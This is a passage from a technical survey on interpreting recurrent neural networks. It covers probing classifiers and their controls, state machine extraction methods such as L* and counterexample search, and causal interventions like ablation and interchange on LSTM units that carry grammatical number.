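The hidden state showed depth much less clearly than the cell state. The tanh function squeezes large values together, so depths of 2 and 3 become 0.96 and 0.995, and the output gate then multiplies them by a varying amount. An experimenter who trained a classifier only on $h_t$ could underestimate how precisely the LSTM counts.

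When the brackets also carried labels such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", no single cell value closely followed the depth of verb phrases, but a linear combination of cell values had a correlation of 0.995 with that depth. A classifier using only 51 of the 1,000 cell values could tell whether a word was inside a verb phrase 99% of the time, compared with about 70% by chance.

LSTMs trained on ordinary text also had near-discrete gate values, but depth was harder to decode from those networks. The most precise counting therefore comes from networks whose input included the brackets, and it is weaker evidence about how an LSTM handles grammar when it has to infer the phrases itself.

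### Classifiers that learn the task themselves

A classifier with enough training data can learn to compute a feature that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose the real task is to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or adjective. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Because the labels are random, a classifier can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang define a classifier's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

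They tested this on ELMo, a language model with two layers of LSTMs that read text in both directions, and on an untrained LSTM that read ELMo's word vectors. The table gives accuracies in percent for a linear classifier and for one with a hidden layer of 1,000 units:

| Hidden states from | Linear, real labels | Linear, random labels | Hidden layer, real labels | Hidden layer, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
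| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 97.3 | 92.8 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 97.0 | 88.2 |

On ELMo's first layer, the two classifiers are almost equally good at the real task, but the one with a hidden layer also memorises random labels very well. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered the classifier's accuracy on random labels to 80.6%, but on real labels only to 97.2%. Dropout, a common way of limiting what a classifier can learn, did not help on this task.

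*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that accuracy on random labels depends only on the classifier. The table supports this doubt, since the same linear classifier scores from 65.2% to 75.7% depending on which hidden states it reads. Control accuracy also reflects how easily individual words can be recognised from the hidden state. In that paper, a prompt-based classifier looked the least selective by this measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

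An alternative method measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Random labels take many bits because they have no pattern to exploit. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), this works without tuning the classifier to make it selective.

Selectivity is still used, and a 2026 review by Barez and colleagues presents it as the check on a classifier's accuracy. However, the random labels have to suit the task. If a network reads only two symbols, giving each one a random label barely tests memory. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) used a different control for small networks trained on parity, bracket depth and a third task. It swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves any link between the label and the position but breaks the link to the symbols.

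Classifiers trained on the real labels predicted bracket depth with 100% accuracy, compared with about 24% for the control classifiers. Random guessing among the eleven possible depths would give 9%, so position alone is a useful cue, and 24% is the fairer baseline. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also controls for position, in transformers, by shuffling labels only among hidden states at the same position.

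### What an untrained network retains

Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM reached 96.3% on parts of speech, only 0.9 points below ELMo's first layer. It could do this because an RNN retains recent inputs even with random weights. In a simple RNN with small weights and no constant term, tanh is nearly linear, so

$$h_t \approx W_x x_t + W_h W_x x_{t-1} + W_h^2 W_x x_{t-2} + \dots$$

Each recent input enters the hidden state through a different matrix. With enough units, a linear classifier can separate these inputs again, although older ones fade if $W_h$ shrinks them.

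Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested whether this explains such high scores. An untrained LSTM came within 3 percentage points of their best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 on a harder task with 1,327 grammatical categories. They suspected that the classifiers were recognising neighbouring words and memorising which labels went with which combinations. Two further results support this:

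- When the classifiers had only 1% of the training data, the untrained LSTM fell below every trained model, and even below a rule that gives each word its most common label.
- When the task was to name a neighbouring word, the untrained LSTM did better than every trained model.

An experimenter should therefore run the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network, preferably with both large and small training sets. If the untrained copy also scores high, the classifier's accuracy is not evidence of learning, although the trained network may still have the feature. The trained network can also score clearly higher. When the task was to find which word each word depends on grammatically, Hewitt and Liang's simplest classifier scored 79.9% on the untrained LSTM and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

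The baseline is especially important for features that are weighted sums of the inputs, such as bracket depth, which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear classifier on the first layer of Jiang's trained four-layer LSTMs scored 0.73 for depth but only 0.10 for parity, which is not a weighted sum of the inputs.

A trained network and an untrained one differ in many ways, so Jiang also compared networks that differed only in what they had learned to predict. All of them read strings with two types of bracket. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others the depth. Jiang then trained classifiers to decode the bracket type from the hidden states of both groups, using test cases chosen so that neither the last four symbols nor the counts of each symbol revealed it.

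For Mamba, a modern relative of the RNN, the classifier predicted the type from the third of four layers with 80% accuracy in networks trained on type and 50%, or chance, in networks trained on depth. Training on depth evidently did not lead networks to keep the type in a form the classifier could read. In larger pretrained models, the difference disappeared once Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy, so the result may not extend beyond small networks.

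### Features that the network does not use

Even a feature that passes all these checks may play no part in the computation. For example, a linear classifier can decode the latest symbol from Network A's hidden state with 75% accuracy on long random strings, although the network doesn't use this information. The classifier is always right when the parity is even and right half the time when it is odd.

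A common test of use is to remove the direction $w$ that the classifier found and see whether the network's accuracy falls. With $\hat w$ as $w$ scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Jiang's main finding is that this often doesn't remove the feature. A new classifier trained on $h'$ was almost always as accurate as the original. For example, if a network stores the same bit $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the classifier reads the first copy, then removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new classifier can still read $y$. The network's accuracy will collapse if it uses the first copy and stay the same if it uses the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs $y$.

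Jiang instead removed one direction after another, training a new classifier each time, until the classifiers fell to chance or 100 of the 128 dimensions had been removed. On parity, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 5%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 97% in the LSTMs, while removing the same number of random directions did not reduce it at all. The LSTMs therefore depended on the directions from which parity could be read, although the removal was incomplete, since new classifiers still reached 86%. Researchers can also use a diagnostic classifier to correct a hidden state and see whether the output improves.

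One of Jiang's Mamba networks still solved the task after the removal of 23 directions from its last layer, even though new linear classifiers for parity then performed at chance. The output depends on the input only through that layer, so the layer must still have contained parity in a form that the linear classifiers missed.

### Features that linear classifiers miss

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a clear case of nonlinear storage. They trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols, from a set of 30, and then repeat them. GRUs with 64 units repeated 97% of the test sequences without an error, so the hidden state after the last symbol must have contained the whole sequence in nearly every case. But a linear classifier could recover only 1% of the sequences from that state, and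 a classifier with a hidden layer only 4%.

In the 64-unit GRUs, the update gates closed gradually and all together as the sequence went on, so each symbol entered the hidden state at a smaller scale than the one before. This suggested that the size of a symbol's contribution marks its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off the symbols one by one.

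A single hidden unit is enough to show how this works. Let the letter a count as +1 and b as −1, and multiply the second letter by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The string "abb" becomes

$$1 - 0.4 - 0.16 = 0.44$$

The first letter outweighs the other two combined, so the positive sign means the first letter is a. Subtracting 1 leaves −0.56, so the second letter is b. Adding 0.4 leaves −0.16, so the third letter is also b. This procedure recovers all eight strings of three letters. A linear classifier, which can only compare the number with a threshold, always gets the first letter right, but gets the second right for at most six of the eight strings and the third for at most five.

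The GRUs can remove symbols in the same way because they receive each output as their next input, which identifies the symbol to subtract. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit GRUs without this feedback, a linear classifier recovered 89% of the sequences. For the original GRUs, they built a classifier that removes one symbol at a time, and it recovered 97% of the sequences. They also used the explanation to change one chosen symbol in the hidden state, and the GRU then repeated the altered sequence correctly 87% of the time.

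Only the GRUs with 48 or 64 units relied on this method alone. In GRUs with 512 or more units, a linear classifier recovered at least 97% of the sequences. Onion storage also suits only tasks where the network reads the symbols back in a fixed order, so it may be uncommon in networks that do more complex tasks. Jiang compared linear classifiers with classifiers that had a hidden layer, using four-layer Mamba networks and transformers. The hidden layer helped by at most 0.75 points at the layers of most interest, but by 6 points for bracket depth in Mamba's first layer.

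## Extracting a state machine from the network

State machine extraction tries to recover both a network's states and the rules for moving between them. A diagnostic classifier can find only features the experimenter thinks to look for, and it doesn't show how the network gets from one value of a feature to the next. Extraction works best for networks that read symbols from a small alphabet and either accept each string (output 1) or reject it (output 0).

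### Grouping the hidden states

Giles and colleagues extracted state machines from trained RNNs in 1992, and Omlin and Giles developed the method further in 1996. It has four steps:

1. Run strings through the network and record the hidden states.
2. Put nearby hidden states into the same group.
3. For each group, record the output and the group that follows after each input symbol.
4. Minimise the resulting machine by merging functionally equivalent states.

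Omlin and Giles formed the groups by dividing the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. According to Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, the search that follows starts from the network's initial state and tries every symbol. A single hidden state from each box determines the output and transitions of the whole box.

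Network A, the parity network with two threshold units, has the hidden states (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1). With $q = 2$, each state has its own box, so the search finds a three-state machine. Minimising this machine merges (0,0) and (1,1), which leaves the two-state parity machine.

A common alternative to boxes is k-means, which chooses $k$ centres and assigns each hidden state to the nearest one, so that the average squared distance is as small as possible. Parity needs two states, so $k = 2$ looks like the natural choice. But (0,0) and (1,1), the two states that belong together, are also the farthest apart. On long random strings, grouping them gives an average squared distance of 1/4, while grouping (1,0) with either of them gives 1/6. The best grouping by this measure therefore mixes odd and even states, and there are two equally good ways to do it. If the first hidden state that the search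 reaches in each group represents that group, the results are:

| Groups | Extracted machine |
|---|---|
| (0,0) / (1,0) / (1,1) | parity |
| (0,0) and (1,0) / (1,1) | always outputs 0 |
| (0,0) / (1,0) and (1,1) | outputs 1 from the first 1 onwards |

In the second row, the search starts at (0,0), which has output 0. Both symbols lead back into the same group, so the search stops there and never reaches (1,1).

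Using more groups than the final machine needs, then minimising, avoids this mistake, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of units. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their method on networks with 8 hidden units, whereas 50 units with $q = 2$ give about $10^{15}$ boxes. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on GRUs with 50 or more units per layer, it did not complete a machine within 1,000 seconds, and the unfinished machines often had over 60,000 states.

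### Learning the machine from questions

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, builds a state machine from a teacher's answers to two kinds of question, without using hidden states. In a membership query, the algorithm asks whether a particular string is accepted. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, a string on which the machine gives the wrong answer.

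L* keeps a table with a row for each string and a column for each ending. Each entry is the teacher's answer for the row's string followed by the column's ending. Two strings whose rows differ must lead to different states. L* starts with one column, for the empty ending, and one state, reached by the empty string. It extends this string by each symbol. If an extension's row matches no existing state's row, the extension leads to a new state, and L* extends it too.

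On parity, this takes five membership queries:

| String | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | first state, "even" |
| 0 | 0 | matches "even" |
| 1 | 1 | new state, "odd" |
| 10 | 1 | matches "odd" |
| 11 | 0 | matches "even" |

Every transition now leads to a known state. L* proposes the two-state machine, the teacher confirms it, and the algorithm stops.

### The cost of a single error

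Now suppose the network gives the right answer on every string except 110100, which contains three 1s but gets the output 0. The five answers above don't change, so L* proposes the same machine as before. This time, the teacher returns 110100 as a counterexample.

L* adds the endings of this string as columns: 0, 00, 100, 0100, 10100 and 110100. The empty string and 11 used to match, but they now differ in the column for 0100. After 11 this ending produces the error, whereas 0100 by itself gets the right answer. L* keeps adding states until every extension matches one again, which happens at nine states:

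| State reached by | Output | Next on 0 | Next on 1 | Ending that produces the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | even | 1 | 110100 |
| 1 | 1 | odd | 11 | 10100 |
| 11 | 0 | 110 | odd | 0100 |
| 110 | 0 | even | 1101 | 100 |
| 1101 | 1 | 11010 | even | 00 |
| 11010 | 1 | 110100 | even | 0 |
| 110100 | 0 (wrong) | odd | even | (empty) |
| even: all other strings with an even count | 0 | even | odd | none |
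| odd: all other strings with an odd count | 1 | odd | even | none |

Each of the first seven states has a different ending that leads to the error, so no two of them are functionally equivalent. By the same argument, one error on a string of length $n$ requires $n+3$ states.

The two-state machine matches the network on 126 of the 127 strings of up to six symbols, and on every longer string. For most purposes it would be the better description of this network. But L* is designed to find an exact match, so it produces a very large machine when a network has many scattered errors.

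### Searching the hidden states for counterexamples

A trained network can serve as the teacher for membership queries, because the experimenter only has to run it on the queried string. Equivalence queries are harder. Testing random strings may miss rare errors. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network's hidden states to search for counterexamples.

Their method explores the network and the proposed machine side by side, starting with all hidden states in a single group. If the two give different outputs for a string, that string is a counterexample. A conflict also arises when one group corresponds to two different states of the machine. Because L* proposes only minimal machines, the machine must accept some ending from one of these states and reject it from the other. The method adds this ending to the strings that led to the group and runs the results through the network. If the network's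 output differs from the machine's on any of them, that string is a counterexample. If the outputs all match, the group was too coarse, so the method splits it and starts again.

We can follow this on network A and the two-state parity machine:

- The search starts at (0,0), which corresponds to "even". A 1 leads to (1,0), which is in the same group but corresponds to "odd". The network's outputs agree with the machine, so the group has to be split.
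- The state (1,1) is nearer to (1,0) than to (0,0), so a split halfway between those two puts (1,1) with (1,0). A second 1 leads to (1,1), which corresponds to "even", and causes the same conflict again.
- After another split, each hidden state has its own group. The search finds no more conflicts and accepts the machine.

In practice, the first split is much finer and produces up to 1,024 groups, so the method is less likely to accept a machine too early.

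The method checks every counterexample on the network, so each one is genuine. It can still accept a wrong machine, because a machine can agree with the groups and differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 GRUs and LSTMs on languages defined by random state machines, and the method recovered exactly the right language in 36 cases. In one other case, it accepted a two-state machine that matched the network poorly.

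The search is much better than random sampling when accepted strings are rare. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM to accept strings of letters and brackets only if the brackets balance. With 400 seconds per run, random sampling led to machines that were correct up to a nesting depth of 2 for the GRU and 3 for the LSTM. The search through hidden states reached a depth of 8 for both. It also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the GRU had made no errors on about 44,600 training strings.

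### An email checker with a perfect score

In one example, Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Their method then found that the LSTM also accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @. Each took less than four seconds to find. The search also produced four other counterexamples, which the LSTM had classified correctly and the proposed state machine had not.

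The perfect test score is less surprising given how Weiss and colleagues made the data. They made the invalid strings by applying up to nine random changes to valid addresses, so most of them probably still contained an @. An LSTM that never checked for an @ could therefore make few errors on this data, and a test set from the same source would not reveal the missing check.

Other methods did not find it either. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Clustering the hidden states with k-means, using up to 100 groups, produced a machine that rejected every string. Such a machine scores 50% on a test set where half the strings are valid, and nearly 100% on random strings, but it contains no information about which strings the LSTM accepts.

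L* did not produce a good description of this LSTM. After 178 seconds it proposed a 134-state machine that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next round of refinement ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small machine could represent what this network had learned. The counterexamples were still useful, because "25.net" shows an error whether or not the extraction finishes.

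### Do similar states cluster?

Methods that group hidden states assume that states with the same role lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, call this the clustering hypothesis. They tested it on simple RNNs, LSTMs and GRUs trained on languages for which they already knew the correct machine, and recorded the network's hidden state and the machine's state at every step. They then measured how far each group $k$ mixes different machine states:

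$$\text{amb}(k) = -\sum_q p_{q,k} \log_{|Q|} p_{q,k}$$

Here $p_{q,k}$ is the fraction of the group's hidden states that correspond to machine state $q$, and $|Q|$ is the number of machine states. The ambiguity is 0 if the whole group corresponds to one machine state, and 1 if its hidden states are split equally among all the machine states. For network A, the group that contains (0,0) and (1,0) has an ambiguity of 0.92 on long random strings.

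The table shows how many networks had zero ambiguity in every group. A regular language is one that a finite state machine can recognise. Context-free languages, such as balanced brackets, can also require a stack, a memory of unlimited depth. For context-free languages, Muškardin and colleagues compared the groups with the machine's current location and the height of its stack. In the table, $n$ is the number of states in the smallest correct machine, or three times its number of locations if it has a stack.

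| Method | Regular (1,350 networks) | Context-free (600 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier given the correct states | 1,235 | 30 |
| k-means with $n$ groups | 49 | 4 |
| k-means with $8n$ groups | 783 | 16 |
| Mean shift, finest setting | 1,331 | 81 |

For regular languages, a linear classifier could usually separate the states perfectly, but k-means almost never could when given only as many groups as the machine had states. This can happen when a network uses several distant hidden states for the same machine state, as Network A does. Muškardin and colleagues likewise conclude that RNNs seem to learn larger machines than necessary.

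Mean shift, which doesn't need the number of groups to be set in advance, did best. But it produced up to 1,500 groups from roughly 2,500 hidden states, and groups that contain only one or two hidden states will rarely be ambiguous. The result for k-means with $8n$ groups is better evidence for the hypothesis, though that method failed on 42% of the networks.

The hypothesis mostly fails for context-free languages. This is partly expected, because no finite set of groups can represent a stack of unlimited height. Muškardin and colleagues expect natural language to be even harder, but they can't test this without a correct machine to compare against. Some researchers are moving to richer machines. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses machines that read tree structures, and *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi,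 Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) handles very large or infinite alphabets.

An imperfect state machine can still help people find errors. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) groups the hidden states of text classifiers and labels each group with common words and phrases. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used DeepSeer identified the causes of wrong predictions more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular method that uses only inputs and outputs. *DeepCover* (Golshanrad and Faghih, 2024) uses similar machines to measure how thoroughly a test set covers a network's states.

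### States that the network seems to merge

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained RNNs on about 500 regular languages. They then tried to decode, from each RNN's hidden state, the state of the smallest state machine that recognises each language. Accuracy was generally not very high and was lower for larger machines. Nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones.

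They then merged pairs of machine states, each time choosing the pair whose merger most improved the decoding. A few mergers were usually enough for high accuracy, and many of them made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the first two states merged were both ones that read a run of letters. In a language of dates, the method tended to merge states at the same position in the string.

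Michalenko and colleagues conclude that RNNs represent a simplified version of the machine, in which some states are merged. But for any two states of a minimal machine, some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. So unless the classifiers missed a difference that the network does represent, the network must make errors on some strings. For example, a network that didn't distinguish letters before the @ from letters after it might accept an address with no @. The email LSTM made this kind of error, although it was a different network trained on a different language. Running such strings through Michalenko and colleagues' networks would help to show whether they merge states or the classifiers missed the difference.

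Training probably explains why the linear classifiers did so much better in Muškardin and colleagues' study. Each of those networks trained on 50,000 strings until it reached perfect validation accuracy three times in a row, while Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings. Among Muškardin and colleagues' networks for regular languages, the more accurate ones also had clearer groups, with a correlation of −0.80 between accuracy and ambiguity. There was no such link for context-free languages.

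### Kolen's objection

John Kolen's *Fool's Gold* (1994) raised the more basic objection that extraction can produce state machines that exist only in the observer's description. An RNN's hidden state is continuous, and the observer chooses how to divide it into groups. For example, we extracted three machines from network A by grouping its states in three ways.

Kolen also pointed to sensitivity to initial conditions, meaning that two hidden states close enough to share a group can still lead to different behaviour later. Onion representations have this property because they store each symbol at a smaller scale than the one before. In the one-unit example with a factor of 0.4, changing the ninth letter changes the hidden state by only about 0.001. Almost any grouping would put the two states in the same group, yet the network can still recover the letter.

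One reply is to check whether the groups are consistent, meaning that all hidden states in a group give the same output and each symbol takes them all into the same next group. If this holds for every hidden state the network can reach, the machine predicts every output correctly, and the groups' consistency is a fact about the network. For network A, the parity grouping passes this check and both k-means groupings fail. In a trained network, however, an experimenter can usually check only a sample of the hidden states.

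Treating two hidden states as the same only if they almost coincide, as van Rossem and Saxe do, reduces the observer's influence. They followed a 100-unit RNN while it learned parity from all strings of up to ten symbols. At first, the extracted machine grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training string. Then states began to merge, until the machine became finite and the network gave correct answers on strings of any length tested. All 103,460 pairs of hidden states that merged agreed on every future output. The observer had set only the distance at which states count as the same, so it would be hard to attribute this pattern to the grouping.

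L* avoids the objection in another way, because it derives its states from the network's outputs rather than from groups of hidden states. Weiss and colleagues point out that specific input strings justify every state in the final machine. A poor grouping of hidden states can make their method miss a counterexample, but it can't add a state that the network's behaviour does not require. However, the machine no longer describes the hidden states at all.

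### From states to programs

A correct table of states can still be hard to read. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turn RNNs into short Python programs. Their system, MIPS, searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly, simplifies its weights without changing its outputs, and groups the hidden states. It then tries to label the groups with bits or whole numbers and looks for short formulas that reproduce the transitions.

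For the addition of two binary numbers, the hidden states formed four groups, which MIPS labelled with two bits, $a$ and $b$. With $c$ and $d$ as the next pair of digits, the program it found was

$$a' = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b' = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is the method taught in school. The bit $a$ is the digit to write down, and $b$ is the digit to carry.

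MIPS found a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, including parity. It failed on some tasks because noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the transition table. It failed on others, such as finding the most frequent digit so far, because the network used continuous quantities, which a method that assumes separate states can't represent.

The extracted program also depends on the experimenter's choices. MIPS tries every way of assigning bits to the groups and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. With four groups there are 24 assignments, all consistent with the same hidden states. The simplification step also changes the program. For the sum of the last five numbers, the program extracted without it was full of constants such as 198 and 483, while the program extracted with it stored the last five numbers and added them up. The two programs have the same outputs. The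 shorter one is easier to understand but describes the original units less directly.

### Markov states without separate groups

Sometimes a network behaves like a state machine even though its hidden states don't divide up in the same way. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied this for hidden Markov models, which move between states at random. Each state has its own probabilities for the next output and the next state, and an observer sees only the outputs. Torre and colleagues gave simple RNNs random noise as input and trained them until their output statistics matched those of a hidden Markov model.

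Without noise, the network's hidden state always settled at the same point, although one might expect a separate stable point for each state of the model. With noise, it moved around a loop, lingering in some regions and passing quickly through others. Where it lingered, the effects of the noise built up until a few units pushed the hidden state on to the next of these regions.

Torre and colleagues then trained networks on models with two, three, four and five states arranged in a chain. The networks did not develop more lingering regions as the number of states grew. They produced the finer gradations in output probability through how they converted position on the loop into output. Someone who knew only that the outputs matched a five-state model could easily have guessed the wrong internal mechanism.

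### What a correct machine leaves open

Testing can establish that an extracted machine agrees with a network on every string only if there is a known limit on the network's number of states, as Moore's bounds require. An experimenter could use a machine that agrees on every string to answer any question about the function the network computes. With such a machine for the email LSTM, for example, they could check whether any accepted string lacks an @ by following a finite number of transitions.

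The minimal machine also sets a lower limit on the number of hidden states the network needs. If two hidden states correspond to different states of the machine, some further input would produce different outputs from them, so they can't be identical. A network whose only error is on 110100 therefore needs at least nine hidden states. Three threshold units have only eight combinations of values, so a network with three such units and no other memory couldn't behave this way.

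Beyond this, the minimal machine adds nothing about a network's mechanism, because it depends only on the function the network computes. Network A and the sign-flipping network have the same minimal machine. Grouping does show a difference before minimising, because network A has three hidden states and the sign-flipping network has two. Minimising removes this evidence, though it makes the machine easier to read.

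In *Automata in Space*, Llarena (2024) takes a more favourable view of what these machines explain. Llarena studied simple RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs trained or built to compute parity, and found that their hidden states follow the transitions of the two-state machine. Llarena concludes that a complete causal explanation of how the networks solve the task need not give individual units a meaning. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain why each input leads to its output. Checking the hidden states directly also gives better evidence than L* alone.

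However, the two-state machine can't predict what happens if a unit fails. If the second unit of network A is stuck at 0, the output stays at 1 after the first 1. In the copy of A with its two units swapped, the same fault keeps the output at 0 forever.

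## Changing the hidden state to test an explanation

Experimenters can deliberately cause faults like the stuck unit in network A, to find out which parts of a hidden state a network uses.

Recording a unit's values can't show whether the network uses that unit. Suppose a unit's value closely follows whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The network may use this unit to predict the verb, or it may use other units that hold the same information. The unit may also follow something else that usually accompanies a plural subject. The correlation would look the same in each case. Changing the unit's value while keeping the input fixed tests whether the network uses it, because the output can change only if later steps depend on the unit.

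Ablation removes a unit's contribution, usually by fixing it at zero or at its mean, and shows whether the network needs the unit. An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim about what part of the hidden state represents. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a donor input up to some step, copies part of the donor's hidden state into the base run, and lets the base run continue. If the copied part carries the feature that determines the answer, the output should now match the donor's. The success rate is the share of input pairs for which it does:

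$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{pairs whose output follows the donor}}{\text{all pairs tested}}$$

The base and donor must have different correct answers. Otherwise, the output would match the donor's even if copying did nothing.

### An interchange on network A

Network A computes parity with two threshold units and outputs $h_1 - h_2$. The base input is 11, which leaves the network in state (1,1), and the donor input is 01, which leaves it in state (1,0). If the next input to both runs is 0, the base run outputs 0 and the donor run outputs 1.

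If we copy only $h_2$ from the donor before the last symbol, the base run's state becomes (1,0), so the difference is 1. After reading the 0, the network then outputs 1, matching the donor's output. Copying only $h_1$ changes nothing, because $h_1$ is 1 in both runs.

One pair could thus suggest that $h_2$ stores the parity and $h_1$ is irrelevant. The table shows the state after copying for every combination of states with different parities:

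| Base state | Donor state | Copy $h_1$ | Copy $h_2$ | Copy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,0) | (1,0), follows donor | (0,0), no change | follows donor |
| (1,1) | (1,0) | (1,1), no change | (1,0), follows donor | follows donor |
| (1,0) | (0,0) | (0,0), follows donor | (1,0), no change | follows donor |
| (1,0) | (1,1) | (1,0), no change | (1,1), follows donor | follows donor |

These four combinations are equally common on long random strings, so the success rate is 50% for either unit and 100% for both together. Copying a unit that the network doesn't use would give 0%, not 50%, because the output would always be the same as the base's. The 50% rate therefore shows that each unit carries part of the parity.

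The same method can confirm that network A doesn't use the latest symbol. The strings 11 and 00 have the same parity but end in different symbols, and copying the whole state from one run to the other changes no later output.

### States that the network never visits

If we set $h_1$ to zero after network A reads 11, the state becomes (0,1), which no input can produce. The output is −1, which isn't a possible answer. At the next step neither unit fires, whether the symbol is 0 or 1, so the network outputs 0. We can learn little from this behaviour about how the network works on real inputs.

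Fixing a unit at its mean can still put the network in a state it never visits on real inputs. The hidden state of the sign-flipping parity network is always 1 or −1, and its mean over long random strings is 0, so mean ablation is the same as zero ablation. Both set the state to 0, and it stays there because multiplying 0 by −1 gives 0. Interchange interventions are safer because each copied value comes from a real input, but they can still create new combinations of values. For example, copying $h_2$ from a run on 11 into a run on 00 also produces (0,1).

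A harmless ablation is hard to interpret too, because the network may have a second copy of the information or may need the removed part only on other tasks. Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, tested this in simple tanh RNNs by removing groups of recurrent connections rather than units. In one network trained to store eight symbols and then replay them, removing one group left accuracy at 100%, while removing another lowered it to 64% (chance is 50%). In a second network that had learned the same task, neither removal had any effect. But in networks trained to generate sine waves, removing the group that was harmless in both earlier networks raised the mean squared error by about twice the variance of the target signal. Dräger also warns that removing a connection may do no harm because the network's activity on these small tasks hardly involves it.

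### Two units that carry grammatical number

The English agreement tests had not shown how an LSTM stores whether a subject is singular or plural. In 2019, Lakretz and colleagues studied this in the language model that Gulordava and colleagues had released, which has 1,300 hidden units in two layers. They generated sentences from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and measured how often the model chose the correct verb form. They then repeated the tests with each unit set to zero in turn.

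Two units stood out. Removing one of them, unit 776, impaired agreement only with plural subjects, and removing the other, unit 988, impaired it only with singular subjects. The table gives accuracies in percent, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Words up to the verb | Intact | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars *greets* | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
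| The boys near the car *greet* | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars *greet* | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly *greets* | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near the car kindly *greet* | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Wikipedia sentences from 2016 | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

No other unit consistently brought accuracy down to about chance on the harder sentences. The split between singular and plural also makes general damage from zeroing an unlikely explanation, since that should lower accuracy on both. The generated sentences mattered because, as the last row shows, the singular unit would not have stood out on the Wikipedia sentences alone.

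The intact model averages about 94% on the four versions of "the boy near the car greets", whereas Marvin and Linzen's LSTM reached only 57% on similar sentences. The two studies used different trained networks, and Marvin and Linzen scored whole sentences rather than just the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues then examined the gates of the two units. When a subject of the right number arrives, the unit's input gate opens and its cell stores a value. Until the verb, the forget gate stays close to 1 and the input gate stays mostly closed, so the cell keeps its value and the noun in between doesn't change it. Just before the verb, the output gate lets the value through. The unit's outgoing weights to singular verbs and to plural verbs form separate groups, so the value makes one verb form more likely than the other. This sequence is what one would design by hand, except that the input gate stays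 slightly open for one step after the subject, possibly because the second noun in a compound noun determines its number.

Removing either of these units made no difference when the subject and verb were close together, as in "the boy greets". To find out why, Lakretz and colleagues trained a classifier to read the subject's number from all the other units, just after the subject. The classifier worked for a few steps, but at a second noun of the opposite number it became wrong almost every time, because the other units had switched to the new noun's number. The researchers identified ten such short-range units, and removing them lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing ten random units did.

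The two long-range units almost always encoded the subject's number correctly, even on sentences where the model chose the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units may interfere in these cases. This could explain why LSTMs often seem to follow the nearer noun while being somewhat sensitive to sentence structure.

### The unit that tracks sentence structure

The number units have to keep their value until the right verb, so something must control their gates. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. Depth normally increases with position in a sentence, so they chose sentences in which the two were unrelated. A linear model that predicted depth from the hidden state explained 85% of the variance on new sentences, and it gave unusually large weights to a small group of units.

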